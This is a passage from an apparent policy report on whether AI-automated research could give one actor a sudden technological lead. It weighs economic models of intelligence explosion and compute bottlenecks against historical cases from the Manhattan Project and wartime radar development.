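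The model omits three things that matter for the larger question. In the model, AI never takes over all research tasks, so it can't describe a company whose AI researchers match human experts at everything. It can represent AI that chooses research directions better than any person could, but only as an efficiency gain on that task. Its chips run only AI researchers, so experiments use no computing power.

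Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, include experiments in their analysis and use a different method, which gives a less favourable estimate. They estimate how much more productive AI research becomes when AI models improve by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI ability. Self-sustaining acceleration would require a gain of at least 15 percent per point. Their rough estimate for the period since AI coding agents launched is about 9 percent, based on how much engineers reportedly benefit from AI. The figure has been rising, so they don't rule out that it will reach the threshold soon.

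Cunningham and colleagues also point out that AI might improve quickly at the narrow task of making AI algorithms more efficient without improving as much at other valuable tasks. A company could then be far ahead on AI research benchmarks and still have little that would endanger anyone outside the field.

### Waiting for the world

In *Thinkism*, an essay on his blog The Technium, the writer Kevin Kelly uses the title word for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He imagines that an AI smarter than any person appears in 2045, and asks what happens the next day. His answer is "not much". He argues that nobody can find out how cells age just by reading everything published about them and thinking hard, because the necessary data don't exist yet. Scientists have to produce them through experiments on living cells, which take days, months or years. Computer simulations run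 faster, but scientists still have to test them against real systems, which can't be sped up. Even physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

Kelly argues against faith in superhuman intelligence, but his argument applies at least as strongly to speed and recall, since neither supplies the missing data. It is weaker against adding more researchers, provided there is enough equipment for all of them. The Technium's *The Thinkism Fallacy*, a shorter restatement, adds that the most persistent scientists sometimes succeed where the smartest fail, because they repeat an experiment until it works. Programs that never tire would have plenty of this persistence.

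Kelly accepts that advanced AI would speed up science, perhaps significantly. He rejects the idea of instant discovery, but a temporal surprise does not require that.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, imagines millions of AI systems that are smarter than Nobel Prize winners and work 10 to 100 times faster than people. He expects their effect to fall between instant transformation and no change. He proposes asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much a little more intelligence helps with a particular task. This depends on what else limits the task.

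His list of such limits begins with the speed of the outside world. Work with cells, animals, hardware and other people takes time, and many experiments have to build on earlier ones. Data can also be lacking, as in particle physics, where researchers have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are so chaotic that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can. Laws and customs, such as the rules for clinical trials, limit what researchers may do. No researcher can get around physical limits such as the speed of light.

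These limits slow some projects more than others. A secret weapons program can ignore rules that would delay a new medicine for years, so human constraints may slow dangerous technology less than useful technology. But the program still has to wait for materials and tests.

Amodei expects the other limits to restrict progress heavily at first, then less as AI finds ways around them. For example, AI might develop a cell test that replaces a slow animal study, or help build a better instrument. He thinks the most important discoveries in biology, mostly new tools and techniques, could come at least ten times faster if there were many more talented and creative researchers.

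Amodei's evidence for this partly favours better researchers and partly favours more of them. A very small number of people make most of these discoveries, often several each, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or the amount of searching. Doubling the number of ordinary biologists might therefore change little compared with copying the best ones. But it took 25 years for anyone to realise that CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system known since the 1980s, could be used to edit genes. Human experts were clearly capable of the idea, so a larger or better-read workforce might have had it sooner. Amodei also believes that many of these discoveries, perhaps most, do not depend on one another, so different groups could pursue them at the same time. The tenfold figure is his judgement as a former biologist, not a measurement.

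Benjamin Jones calculates an answer to Amodei's question. About a third of research spending goes on things other than labour. If σ is 0.5 and all of these non-labour inputs became infinitely productive, progress would be only 2.25 times as fast, because the human tasks would limit it. But many of these inputs are microscopes, buildings and particle accelerators, which AI can't replace. If AI did only half of the non-labour tasks and became infinitely good at them, progress would be 1.44 times as fast.

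Progress speeds up much more when machines also take over human tasks. If infinitely productive machines did all of today's non-labour tasks and 90 percent of the human ones, progress could be up to 225 times as fast. If they did only a quarter of the human tasks, it could be at most four times as fast. Jones therefore expects enormous gains in fields that consist almost entirely of thinking, such as pure mathematics and software design, and perhaps only modest ones in drug development or particle physics.

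### Can thinking replace computing power?

The need for physical experiments limits AI research more than mathematics but less than particle physics. AI experiments run on computers, so researchers don't have to wait for cells to grow, but the largest experiments use huge numbers of chips for months. A company with millions of AI systems doing research might make up for a shortage of chips by planning its experiments better. That depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power, which measures how easily one can replace the other.

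Economists can estimate this elasticity from how buyers respond to prices. If computing power becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and AI companies respond by using about 20 percent more of it per researcher, the elasticity is about 2. When the elasticity is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and companies spend a growing share of their budgets on whichever gets relatively cheaper. When it is below 1, the inputs are complements, and a growing share goes to whichever gets relatively more expensive, because companies can't easily replace it with the other.

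*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) applies this method to OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using estimates of each company's staff, wages, computing power and chip rental prices from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became far cheaper relative to wages, and the companies spent a larger share of their money on it. This yields an elasticity of 2.58, so labour and computing power look like strong substitutes.

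They then changed one assumption. As AI models grow, researchers may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about them, so the important input may be the number of experiments near the scale of the largest current models. Over the period, the models grew faster than computing power got cheaper, so each of these experiments became more expensive, and its cost rose faster than wages. The companies nevertheless shifted their spending from labour to computing power, as they would if labour could not replace large experiments. Under the new assumption, the estimated elasticity is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

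The same spending decisions therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether researchers need computing power in general or experiments at the largest scale. Suppose labour and computing power start out equally important, and a company multiplies its researchers by 1,000 without buying any chips. In Whitfill and Wu's equation, total research effort rises about 330-fold if the elasticity is 2.58, and not at all if it is zero.

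Neither estimate is strong. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing power used for training, a ratio based on a single report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this assumption is especially harmful to the second estimate, because it implies that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed.

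The first estimate also depends on how Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of computing power, and an alternative method lowers it from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the result as qualitatively similar, but the change crosses 1, the threshold between substitutes and complements. In their model, an elasticity below 1 rules out a software intelligence explosion unless ideas get easier to find as the field advances, which they consider fairly implausible.

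An elasticity slightly below 1 would still allow a large burst of progress. At 0.89, the company with 1,000 times as many researchers would get about 16 times as much research effort from the same chips.

Much depends on how well small experiments predict large ones. If a test at a thousandth of full scale is informative enough, a company can run a thousand such tests with the computing power needed for one full-scale experiment. Whitfill and Wu assume that the smallest informative test stays a fixed fraction of full scale. Researchers with far more time to analyse small tests might lower that fraction, and so might a company that stopped enlarging its models for a while and used its chips for more experiments at the existing size. The historical data can't show how well either would work. They also can't show the effect of speed, because the companies could hire more people but not faster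 ones.

### Relief from other sectors

A shortage of chips or laboratory equipment may not last if AI also improves the industries that make them. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a working paper of the US National Bureau of Economic Research, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model research in several connected sectors. Progress in one sector makes research in others more productive, as when better chips allow more software experiments. Higher economic output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two effects together outweigh the tendency of ideas to get harder to find.

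So no single sector has to sustain the acceleration alone. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues automate all software research but only 5 percent of research in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. Bottlenecks do not change this outcome as long as AI takes over tasks quickly enough. That condition is demanding because, as Tadepalli's ceiling shows, if AI takes over slowly, the tasks still left to people keep limiting overall progress. Cunningham and colleagues add that power supplies, capital or the growth of the wider economy may limit how fast computing power can expand.

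A surprise is also less likely if an acceleration depends on other sectors to relieve its bottlenecks. A company can improve its software without outsiders noticing, but new chip factories, power stations and laboratories would be harder to hide. The company would also depend on suppliers who may sell the same equipment to its rivals. An acceleration that draws on the rest of the economy may go further than one confined to software, but other companies and governments would have more chance to see it coming and share in it.

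## The Manhattan Project

During the Second World War, the Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs by spending heavily on several approaches at once. It gave the United States a lead of about four years, and it shows how much time a country can save with money, staff and parallel work. Its researchers thought at human speed, so it offers no direct evidence about faster thinking.

The project started slowly. In December 1938, the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. The split, called fission, releases energy and more neutrons, which can split more atoms in a chain reaction. Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt in August 1939 that such reactions might make extremely powerful bombs possible. According to the US Department of Energy's official history (2010), the government's first outlay, in February 1940, was $6,000.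 Work sped up after a British committee estimated in July 1941 that a bomb could be ready in about two years, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December. By the spring of 1942, the project had plenty of money but too little time. General Leslie Groves took charge that September, and his staff tested the first bomb less than three years later, on 16 July 1945. American aircraft bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August.

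Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts the project's cost at $1.89 billion by the end of 1945. Fehner and Gosling (2012), in *The Manhattan Project*, give $2.2 billion, which matches accounts that run to the end of 1946. Oak Ridge in Tennessee, the site of the uranium plants, took 63 percent of the $1.89 billion, and Hanford in Washington state, which made plutonium, took 21 percent. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, took only 4 percent.

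Similarly, most of the workforce built or ran factories. The historian Alex Wellerstein reports in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project* (2013) that the workforce peaked at 125,310 in June 1944, of whom a couple of thousand at most worked at Los Alamos. Turnover was so high that contractors made about 610,000 hires by the end of 1946, and Wellerstein estimates that roughly half a million people had worked on the bomb by August 1945. The project therefore tested parallel effort in general, and only to a small extent tested what happens when a country multiplies its researchers.

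### Several routes to one material

A bomb needs a material that can sustain a very fast chain reaction, and physicists knew of two candidates, uranium-235 and plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7 percent of natural uranium. It is chemically identical to the common form, uranium-238, and only slightly lighter, so separating the two is very hard. Plutonium is easier to separate from uranium because it is a different element, but someone has to make it first, and the chemist Glenn Seaborg had identified it only in February 1941.

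Four methods eventually went into production. The costs are Brookings' figures to the end of 1945.

| Method and plant | How it works | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic separation (Y-12, Oak Ridge) | A magnetic field bends the path of lighter atoms more sharply | $478 million |
| Gaseous diffusion (K-25, Oak Ridge) | Lighter molecules pass more readily through a porous barrier, over many stages | $512 million |
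| Thermal diffusion (S-50, Oak Ridge) | Lighter molecules gather near the hot wall of a tall column and rise | $16 million |
| Reactors (Hanford) | Uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium | $390 million |

Nobody could tell in advance which methods would work. With the electromagnetic equipment of 1940, a single machine would have needed 27,000 years to produce one gram of uranium-235. Many scientists at first thought the centrifuge, a fast-spinning cylinder that separates heavier gas from lighter, was the most promising method. It received much of the early funding, but the project cancelled its centrifuge plant in November 1942. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) notes that the ranking of the five leading methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943.

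James Conant, a chemist who helped direct the work, cited this uncertainty as a reason to keep all five. In May 1942 he wrote that their completion dates might differ by six months or a year, and that anyone who dropped some of them might be "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". Officials then expected each route to cost about $100 million, but the three large plants in the table each cost four to five times as much.

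By the spring of 1944, neither of the two big plants was enriching uranium well enough. Thermal diffusion, which a government committee had rejected in 1940, was still an option because the physicist Philip Abelson had kept working on it for the Navy. In June 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, suggested using it for a first, slight enrichment and feeding the product into the other plants. Groves gave an engineering firm 90 days to build 21 copies of Abelson's experimental unit, and the resulting plant took less than 1 percent of the budget. By April 1945, uranium was passing from thermal diffusion to gaseous diffusion to electromagnetic separation. *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) says that this combination very probably saved the uranium bomb.

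### The failure of the plutonium gun

Los Alamos also worked on several bomb designs. In the gun design, a conventional explosive fires one piece of fissile material into another. In the implosion design, explosives surrounding a plutonium core compress it. A third design, the "Super", would have used nuclear fusion, but Oppenheimer and his colleagues knew that it could not be ready during the war.

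The gun design came first because engineers had long experience with artillery. Most of the work went into a plutonium version, since a gun that worked with plutonium would also work with uranium after minor changes. Oppenheimer assigned a small group to implosion as a backup.

Plutonium atoms sometimes split without being hit, and if this happens too often, the chain reaction starts before the two pieces have come together and the bomb fizzles. The first samples, from a particle accelerator in Berkeley, had suggested an acceptable rate. In April 1944 Los Alamos received the first plutonium from a test reactor at Oak Ridge, and its rate was five times higher. The cause was plutonium-240, as Seaborg had warned. The Department of Energy explains that plutonium left in a reactor picks up extra neutrons, which turn some of it into this heavier form. On 17 July 1944 the project's leaders gave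 up the plutonium gun.

The project now had what Lenfle calls a bomb design without a material, because the gun still suited uranium but Oak Ridge had not produced enough of it. Plutonium would soon be available, but only an untried design could use it.

Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory around implosion within two weeks. He could build on the backup group's experiments and on a faster, more symmetrical compression that the mathematician John von Neumann had proposed in late 1943. The laboratory fixed the design around the end of February 1945. The July test and the Nagasaki bomb both used it.

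### What money could compress

Groves saved time mainly by starting each step before finishing the previous one. By November 1942 the leaders had decided to go straight from research to full-scale production, although nobody had yet achieved a chain reaction. The physicist Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieved one on 2 December. The chemical company DuPont designed and built Hanford while scientists were still working out the processes, and while a smaller trial plant at Oak Ridge was still in progress.

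In October 1942 Groves asked the Chicago scientists how accurate their estimate of the material needed for each bomb was. He expected an error of perhaps 25 or 50 percent, but they told him it was correct within a factor of ten. He compared himself to a caterer who must prepare for anywhere between ten and a thousand guests. With enough money, he could go ahead without a more accurate estimate and accept that some of what he built might turn out useless.

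Money also bought labour and scarce goods. The workforce went from almost nothing to its peak in 22 months. When copper ran short, the Treasury lent 15,000 tons of silver for the electromagnetic plant, according to *Reflections on "Making the Atomic Bomb"* (2023), a Windows on Theory essay about Richard Rhodes's history of the project.

But the project had serial depth, because some steps had to wait for others. Nobody could measure reactor-made plutonium until a reactor had made some, so physicists did not discover the fatal flaw in the plutonium gun until April 1944. Ten times as many physicists at Los Alamos would not have had a sample to measure any sooner. The full test then had to wait for both the implosion design and enough plutonium from Hanford.

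A larger staff could still have shortened the delay caused by the crisis of July 1944. Seaborg's warning gave Los Alamos a reason to develop implosion fully from the beginning, and with more people Oppenheimer could have done that without taking anyone off the gun. Faster researchers could have shortened the seven months of design work that followed the crisis, although they would still have had to wait for test explosions.

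### The arithmetic of parallel paths

After the war, economists at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force, studied when such duplication makes sense. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) concluded that parallel paths are most clearly worthwhile when the advance sought is large, the best approach is very uncertain, and prototypes are cheap compared with the final system.

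If each path fails with probability q, and the paths are independent, the chance that at least one of N paths succeeds is 1 − q^N. If each path has a 30 percent chance of success by a given date, the chance that at least one succeeds by then is 51 percent with two paths, 66 percent with three and 83 percent with five. Each new path adds less than the one before, because it matters only if all the others fail.

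Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of a problem that would defeat every path, such as a mistake in the underlying physics, while each path's overall chance of success is still 30 percent. The chance that at least one of five paths succeeds is then 72 percent instead of 83, and adding more paths can never raise it above 80. The flaw in the plutonium gun was a shared problem of this kind, because it threatened to make plutonium useless for a bomb regardless of how it was produced. Copies of one AI system could also fail together because they share biases.

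Nelson's 1961 article on the subject, which Scherer explains, also considers cost and time. An air force wants a new fighter aircraft. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. There is a 40 percent chance that the prototype turns out to be a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months to complete. Otherwise it is a poor one, which needs another $100 million and 50 months. The air force builds one or more prototypes side by side and completes a good one if it has one. On average, this gives:

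| Prototypes | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90 million | 58 months |
| 2 | $88 million | 51 months |
| 3 | $91 million | 46 months |
| 5 | $104 million | 42 months |

A second prototype saves both time and money. Beyond two, the air force has to spend more money to save more time. If saving a month is worth $1 million, three prototypes are best. Lenfle reports that, more generally, RAND's studies found that returns fall rapidly beyond three or four parallel trials.

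Scherer considers an option that Nelson left out: building one prototype at a time and starting another only if the last was poor. With up to three attempts, this costs $80 million on average but takes 66 months. Since building in sequence is cheaper, the case for parallel paths depends on how much an early result is worth. In wartime Washington, an early result was worth almost any price because a German bomb seemed to be on the way.

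Even with an unlimited number of prototypes, the air force in Nelson's example needs 20 months to build them and 20 more to complete a good one. Parallel work alone can therefore make the project at most 1.45 times as fast, by cutting the expected time from 58 months to 40. It protects the air force from choosing a slow path without shortening the fastest one.

Trying many approaches in parallel helps more when each one is unlikely to succeed. If each has a 5 percent chance, it takes 59 independent approaches to have a 95 percent chance that at least one works. Few human organisations could staff that many, but a company with millions of AI researchers could, provided that each approach needed little besides thought. Each of the Manhattan Project's methods needed a plant, so the project could afford only a few.

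The project did not quite follow Nelson's model, in which managers pick one winner and drop the rest. Lenfle finds that until mid-1944 the project's leaders treated the methods as competitors, and that this approach led to a dead end. They recovered by moving staff from the gun to implosion, adding a method they had earlier rejected, and combining three uranium processes, none of which had been good enough by itself. The combination worked partly because all three plants produced uranium enriched in uranium-235, so one plant's output could serve as another's input.

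In *Lost Roots* (2010), Lenfle and Christoph Loch contrast this with modern project management, which fixes the goal and the design at the outset, then proceeds in phases. The Manhattan Project began with a mission beyond what was then possible, and its managers found solutions by trial and error and by trying several approaches in parallel. Lenfle argues that this required leaders who understood every path and had the power to move people between them. On 18 July 1944, just after the decision to drop the plutonium gun, Oppenheimer told Groves that for the next month the laboratory should be able to resume work on it with a delay of no more than a month. He also held a weekly meeting for the scientific staff so that each group could see how its work fitted in.

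### What else success required

The physics behind the Manhattan Project was unusually well developed when the project began. In *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, Martin and Halina argue that the hard scientific work came before 1942 and that the project needed very little new nuclear physics. It faced a difficult but clear engineering problem, and after the first test everyone involved knew they had solved it. Martin and Halina think a crash program would be a much riskier investment in a field whose principles are unknown, which is one reason they distrust comparisons with a national AI project.

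Fission was public knowledge in 1939, and Windows on Theory lists six countries, including Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union, where scientists independently saw that it might lead to a bomb. But building one was still hard, because the published knowledge was full of gaps. Henry Smyth, a physicist who wrote the US government's official report in 1945, described the subject as it stood in 1940 as more of an art than a science, and physicists of equal ability often made conflicting predictions. The missing pieces were mostly measurements, materials and processes, which a large, well-funded staff can produce. The most important point for the wider question is that a weapon that changed world politics came from an idea many experts already had, and the country that built it first differed from the others mainly in how much effort it made.

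The project also had extraordinary people. Many of the physicists who had created the new field fled Central Europe in the 1930s, and many of them settled in the United States. Lenfle names seven participants who had won or would later win Nobel Prizes, among them Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and James Chadwick. Von Neumann's suggestion on implosion shows what one such person could contribute in a visit. All of them were human, so the project needed no qualitative advantage in the sense used here. But merely good experts might have missed some of their ideas or found them later, and there was no second Manhattan Project without them to compare.

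Industrial capacity mattered at least as much. Wellerstein (2013) calculates in *The price of the Manhattan Project* that about 80 percent of the project's spending went to plants that produced fissile material. Oppenheimer told Congress in 1945 that without scientists there would have been no bomb, but that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb".

Germany comes close to that second case. It had Werner Heisenberg and other leading physicists, and although they made mistakes, their understanding was not far behind the Allies'. But Germany never turned its research into an industrial program, and Wellerstein considers this far more important than anything Heisenberg got wrong. A government with a million excellent AI physicists in 1942, but without the factories to produce uranium for a bomb, would probably have had good designs it couldn't build.

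However, those physicists might have found a cheaper way to make the material. The project abandoned the centrifuge as unworkable, but it later became the preferred method of poorer countries. Whether more or faster researchers could have made it work by 1945 is uncertain, because it needed better machinery as well as better understanding. But research can reduce the amount of industry a weapon needs, and the plants at Oak Ridge were so large partly because the engineers had little time to find a better method.

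The project is also a famous success, and a fair test of crash programs has to include the failures. This single case shows that massive parallel effort can bring a technology forward by years when the principle is known and the industry exists. Windows on Theory suggests that without the project the bomb would have arrived several years later, probably in multiple countries at about the same time.

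### The end of the monopoly

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and six weeks after the American test. Langan Riekhof and Lin write that this was at least five years earlier than intelligence estimates had anticipated, citing a July 1948 memorandum from the director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) to President Truman. That memorandum gave mid-1953 as the most probable date and mid-1950 as the earliest possible one, so the test came about four years before the date it considered most probable. Either way, the United States badly misjudged how long its lead would last. It had earlier overestimated Germany's progress toward a bomb, and that overestimate had driven the whole effort.

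Spying explains part of the error. The physicist Klaus Fuchs and others gave the Soviet Union details of the implosion design and of problems in running reactors. Windows on Theory reports Rhodes's estimate that this espionage probably saved the Soviet program two years, which suggests that the American lead would otherwise have been about six years. American security officers followed Oppenheimer and other senior scientists but failed to discover how much information was leaking.

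The Soviet Union would have known about the project even without spies. Physicists in several countries noticed that their American colleagues had suddenly stopped publishing, and inferred that the United States was working on fission. The project astonished the American public in August 1945, but the Soviet Union, the main future rival of the United States, already knew about it. Stalin had authorised a small program in 1942, and he expanded it massively after the destruction of Hiroshima proved that the bomb worked and gave him a reason to end the American lead.

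Catching up still required an industrial effort on a similar scale. Wellerstein cites estimates that about 600,000 people worked on the first Soviet bomb, a share of the population similar to the American project's. The Soviet Union could copy a design but had to build its own plants, which probably explains much of the four-year gap.

The American lead was a dangerous surprise for Japan. The attack on Hiroshima came only three weeks after the first test, and Japan had neither a comparable weapon nor a defence. The bombs killed an enormous number of people and, according to Fehner and Gosling, helped end the war. Japan surrendered on 14 August.

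The monopoly achieved much less against the Soviet Union. It gave the United States a deterrent in Europe while American conventional forces were rapidly going home. But it did not stop the Soviet Union from extending its control over Eastern Europe or persuade Stalin to give up his own program. In June 1946 the American envoy Bernard Baruch proposed an international authority that would control all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because it wanted its own bomb and would not give up its veto over the authority's decisions.

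The United States did not press its advantage as hard as it might have. By the end of August 1945 it had made four bombs or test devices and exploded three of them. Monthly spending on the project fell from $111 million in August 1944 to about $12 million in July 1946, while Congress argued over who should run it. That month the military was still exploding bombs at Bikini atoll in the Pacific to learn what they did to ships. A government with more bombs and fewer scruples might have used the four years of monopoly to attack the Soviet Union, or to threaten it until it stopped work on its own bomb. American choices, as well as the limits of the weapon, therefore limited what the monopoly achieved.

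The Soviet test in 1949 helped push the United States towards thermonuclear weapons, which use fusion and can be hundreds of times more powerful than the Hiroshima bomb. Washington had underestimated the Soviet Union before the test, but advocates of an all-out program now relied on exaggerated estimates of Soviet capabilities.

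## Radar and other military technology races

Radar development is a test of whether fast research can keep one side ahead of an opponent who adapts. Radar engineers faced enemies who jammed, evaded or copied whatever they built, and they then had to build something better. The designers of the atomic bomb didn't have this problem, because nothing their enemies did could change how plutonium behaves.

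A radar set sends out pulses of radio waves and picks up their echoes. The delay of an echo gives the distance to a ship or aircraft, and the antenna gives its direction.

### One invention, several inventors

During the 1930s, Britain, Germany, the United States and other countries developed radar independently. Each guarded its work as a secret that might decide a war, unaware that its rivals had reached similar results. When British and American officials compared their work in September 1940, they found that a British set and a US Navy set used the same frequency and shared key features.

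The British radar program began early in 1935, when a government committee asked whether a radio beam could stop an aircraft engine or kill a pilot. The radio expert Robert Watson-Watt and his assistant Arnold Wilkins answered that it could not, but that aircraft disturb radio reception and might be detectable that way. On 26 February they detected an aircraft in a test with improvised equipment. By 1939 Chain Home, a line of radar stations along the coast, could detect aircraft more than 100 miles away.

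The National Academies list British radar as an example of temporal surprise and credit the equipment itself, which they say had greater range and accuracy than "limited and unreliable" German systems. Other accounts contradict much of this. *Deflating British Radar Myths of World War II* (1997), a US military study, concludes that Germany had some of the world's best radar designs in 1939, while Britain's Chain Home was a technological dead end with serious shortcomings. *Dreams and Visions* (Judkins, 2020) explains that German engineers designed their first sets to aim guns, so they built in more accurate ways of measuring distance. Chain Home did outrange Freya, the German early-warning set, by about 100 miles to 75. But its stations faced out to sea and could not follow aircraft that had crossed the coast, and their bearings could be off by up to 12 degrees.

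Britain's real advantage was the system that Air Chief Marshal Hugh Dowding built around the radar. Stations telephoned their reports to a central filter room, where staff reconciled conflicting positions and marked each enemy formation on a large map. They passed the relevant information from the map to regional headquarters, which chose the squadrons. Local controllers guided the pilots by radio. Before the war, commanders thought it excellent if 30 to 50 percent of fighter flights met the enemy. During the Battle of Britain in 1940, the average was about 90 percent.

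The British began working out this procedure before they had the radar network. In the summer of 1936 the Royal Air Force (RAF) started seven months of interception exercises, assuming that radar would one day give fifteen minutes' warning. Controllers first tried trigonometry and mechanical calculators, which were too slow. Henry Tizard, the committee's chairman, then suggested a shortcut based on an isosceles triangle. By the end of the year, more than 90 percent of interceptions succeeded when the bombers held a known altitude.

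Germany knew about radar but underrated this use of it. According to the RAF Museum's *RADAR*, Hermann Göring, head of the German air force, doubted in August 1940 that attacking the radar sites was worthwhile, because no attack had yet put one out of action. Physics World's *How Britain was saved by radar* compares the British system with Pearl Harbor, where the United States had adequate radar but no effective plan for using it. Operators there tracked the approaching Japanese aircraft, but the Americans were expecting a delivery of their own planes and assumed the echoes were friendly.

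British radar in 1940 therefore fits the category of new uses for available technology at least as well as that of temporal surprise. Faster researchers could have produced better sets sooner, but could not so easily have replaced the telephone lines, the trained staff or the months of practice with real aircraft.

### From the laboratory to the battlefield

British, German and American engineers knew that microwaves, radio waves only centimetres long, would improve radar. Antennas could be small enough for aircraft, and narrower beams would give sharper images. But nobody could generate enough microwave power. The best American device produced about one watt at a wavelength of ten centimetres, and the US Army had given up on microwave radar in 1936.

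In February 1940 John Randall and Harry Boot, two physicists at the University of Birmingham, built a cavity magnetron that produced kilowatts of power, about a thousandfold improvement. Engineers in the Soviet Union and Japan had made similar devices in the late 1930s but had not turned them into a major radar program. Human experts were therefore capable of inventing the magnetron, but larger and better-funded teams had missed it. A bigger workforce might have found it sooner, but only if the extra people had tried new approaches instead of joining work on existing ones.

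Britain lacked the industrial capacity to exploit the magnetron fully. In September 1940 Tizard led a mission that gave it to the United States, and within weeks American officials had set up the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to develop it. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, its successor, the name was meant to suggest nuclear physics, which most people considered too immature to affect the war.

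The staff of MIT's Radiation Laboratory grew from about 20 scientists in November 1940 to nearly 3,900 people in August 1945, including about 1,200 scientists and engineers. At its peak the laboratory spent close to $4 million a month. It developed more than 100 radar systems and, according to MIT News, designed almost half of the radar deployed in the war.

The laboratory's physicists, few of whom had ever worked on radar, built their first prototype in less than two months. They held their first group meeting on 11 November 1940 and picked up echoes from the Boston skyline on 4 January 1941. Getting equipment to the forces usually took much longer.

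| System | In the laboratory | In the field |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft radar for finding ships and submarines | First detected submarines in March 1941 | Ten bombers received sets from February 1942 |
| SCR-584, for aiming anti-aircraft guns | Tracked an aircraft automatically in May 1941 | Entered combat in early 1944 |
| Loran, for long-range navigation | Project group formed in January 1941 | Began regular service in October 1942 |
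| Microwave Early Warning | Conceived in the months after Pearl Harbor | First set reached England in January 1944 |
| Cadillac, for extending a fleet's view over the horizon | Navy requested it in February 1944 | First production set arrived in March 1945 |

Faster research alone might have done little to speed up the SCR-584 radar. Work on it began around the start of 1941, the Army ordered it in April 1942, and it reached combat almost two years later. If the research before the order had taken no time, the whole project would have gone only about 1.7 times as fast.

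This estimate is somewhat too pessimistic, because research continued after the order. An exact copy of a prototype often did not perform like the original, so factories had to re-engineer it with the laboratory's help. The laboratory also set up a workshop to build small numbers of urgently needed sets by hand. General Electric, for example, could not deliver the Microwave Early Warning radar before 1945, so the only sets used in the war were five that the laboratory had built.

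A larger staff mainly let the laboratory develop more systems at once, but it did not make every system quick to develop. In the summer of 1945 Cadillac took up about a fifth of all technical staff time, but it arrived too late to affect the war. Loran, by contrast, needed a group of only 73 people to provide navigation over about 30 percent of the Earth's surface.

### Measure and countermeasure

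The magnetron gave the Allies their clearest advantage at sea. German submarines carried receivers that detected the older, long-wave radar, so crews could dive before an attack. These receivers could not detect the magnetron's ten-centimetre waves. In the first twenty days of March 1943, submarines sank 95 Allied ships and the Allies destroyed only 12 submarines. In May the Allies lost 45 ships and destroyed 41 submarines, and Germany withdrew its submarines from the North Atlantic. Long-range bombers, which had closed a gap in air cover, and codebreakers, who were reading German messages, also contributed to this reversal.

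Germany had fallen behind partly because of its own early decision to halt long-range research, which Judkins blames for keeping it from adopting the magnetron until after it had captured Allied equipment. It obtained its first magnetron in February 1943, three years after the device was invented, from the wreck of a British bomber near Rotterdam. German engineers then copied the bomber's radar. The Allies could not use the magnetron over enemy territory without eventually losing one to the Germans, but by late 1943 they had three-centimetre sets that German receivers could not detect.

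Other leads were shorter. The glossary in *Journal 28 Seminar Electronic Warfare* lists dozens of devices that each side built to defeat the other's. One was Monica, a radar in the tails of British bombers that warned of approaching fighters. Germany responded with Flensburg, a receiver that let its night fighters find the bombers by homing in on Monica's signals.

Chaff is the best-known case of both sides having the same countermeasure. It consists of metal foil strips that fill a radar screen with false echoes when cut to the right length for the enemy's wavelength. Germany tested chaff and then shelved it for fear that the enemy would copy it. Michael Handel called this policy "ostrich-like", but Britain had chaff ready in 1942 and held it back for more than a year for the same reason.

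Britain had a plausible reason to delay using chaff, which helps whichever side is doing more bombing. By the summer of 1943, Germany had few bombers left to send against Britain. On the night of 24 July, Britain sent 791 aircraft to attack Hamburg under the cover of chaff and lost only 12. Within weeks Germany was using fighters that found the bombers by the light of searchlights and fires, and it soon introduced a radar on a wavelength that the existing chaff did not disturb. In March 1944 the RAF lost 95 of the 795 bombers it sent to Nuremberg. Moonlight and a predictable route contributed to those losses, but the advantage from chaff had clearly shrunk in eight months.

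Handel's rule that rivals develop important weapons at about the same time rests on what he called "the universal logic of science". He therefore advised governments to assume that the enemy knows as much as they do. Radar and chaff fit this rule well. The magnetron fits only partly, because several countries invented one but did not exploit it equally. The atomic bomb shows that a lead can still last four years if building the weapon requires an enormous industrial effort.

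Handel's rule also assumes that the rivals have broadly similar researchers. Two countries with comparable physicists who read the same journals will tend to reach the same ideas within a few years of each other. If one country could do fifty years of research in a single year, the logic of science would still be universal, but the two countries would no longer develop the same weapons at about the same time.

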